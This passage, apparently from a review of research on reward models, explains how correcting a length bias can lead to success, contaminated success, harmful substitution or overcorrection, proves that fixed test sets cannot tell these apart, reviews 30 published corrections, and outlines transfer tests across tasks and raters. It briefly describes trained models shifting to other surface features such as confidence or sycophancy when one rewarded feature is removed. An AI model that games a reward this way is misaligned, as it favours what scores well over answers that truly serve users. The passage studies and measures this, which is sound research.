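| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

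They classify the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution. Another category covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to fit them, for example on whether people or a language model supplied the labels. This category comes closest to addressing whether a correction carries over to new raters.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell these outcomes apart

Most evaluations of reward models use a fixed set of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training leads the model to write new answers, which depend on the model it started from.

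Their proof uses answers with three traits: length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the traits are unrelated to one another. In a starting model's own answers, they may be related, so when training stops rewarding length, the other traits shift too:

change in confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

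change in quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

A covariance is positive if two traits tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Both covariances describe the starting model's answers. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Four starting models with different covariances give four outcomes.

| In the starting model's answers | Confidence after correction | Quality after correction | Outcome |
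|---|---|---|---|
| Longer ones are worse | Unchanged | Rises | Success |
| Longer ones are more confident and worse | Falls | Rises | Contaminated success |
| Longer ones are more confident and slightly better | Falls | Falls slightly | Harmful substitution |
| Longer ones are better | Unchanged | Falls | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, so the test scores are identical. Confidence falls in the substitution row, which hardly amounts to exploiting another feature, but the classification counts any change. The argument doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If longer answers were less confident in the starting model, confidence would rise after the correction, and the test scores would still be identical.

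The proof shows only that test scores can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark predicted results in use fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when it was used to train a model. Test scores are therefore useful for comparing reward models in general, but they leave considerable doubt about any single correction.

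The remedy is to train a model with the original reward and with the corrected one, then measure the quality and surface features of its answers in each case. The researchers prove that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart, provided that the evaluator can measure true quality and has listed the relevant features. A bias in a feature missing from the list could still grow unnoticed.

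They then reviewed 30 published corrections against this standard, and none had reported enough evidence to establish success. Five had lowered quality in at least one setting. These include the work of Bu and colleagues, where balancing lowered quality although their adaptive method raised it. For two others, the evidence came from the researchers' own tests. In one, removing activation directions lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's length-controlled win rate to 46.2%. Another twelve, including the method of Zhao and colleagues, had improved quality without adequate checks on other features. The remaining thirteen had not isolated or measured the correction's effect on quality. Missing evidence does not mean that a correction failed, and some of the twelve may well have succeeded. But none of the studies had measured confidence in the trained model's answers, the feature that changed in the length-penalty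 experiment.

### What a transfer test would need

Researchers could test whether a correction carries over by fitting it on one task with one group of raters, then applying it unchanged to other tasks or raters. They would compare the results with those from no correction and from a correction refitted to the new setting. If only the refitted correction worked, the method would be sound but its original estimates would not carry over. If neither correction worked, the problem would lie in the method itself.

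Studies of whether a correction carries over would have to sort the tasks without using the raters' votes, have every group of raters judge the same answers, and report the size and direction of the preference that remains for each task and group. A measure of quality independent of the votes would show whether the correction had removed a bias or a justified preference. For corrections used in training, Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two unrelated language models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers.

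They also propose testing a correction across raters by fitting it once to people's judgments and once to a language model's, training a model with each version, and checking whether the outcomes fall into the same category. They show with mathematical examples that the category can change with the data, but their training experiment did not compare corrections fitted to different raters' labels.

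The studies described here contain only parts of such a test. Bu and colleagues changed the task and the raters together, and *One Bias After Another* moved a correction from mathematics to mixed requests without varying the human raters. Neither held a correction fixed while different groups of people judged the same answers. It would be easier to test tasks alone, using existing arena votes. An analyst could estimate style coefficients from requests for explanations, apply them unchanged to coding and writing requests, and see which preferences remained and in which direction.
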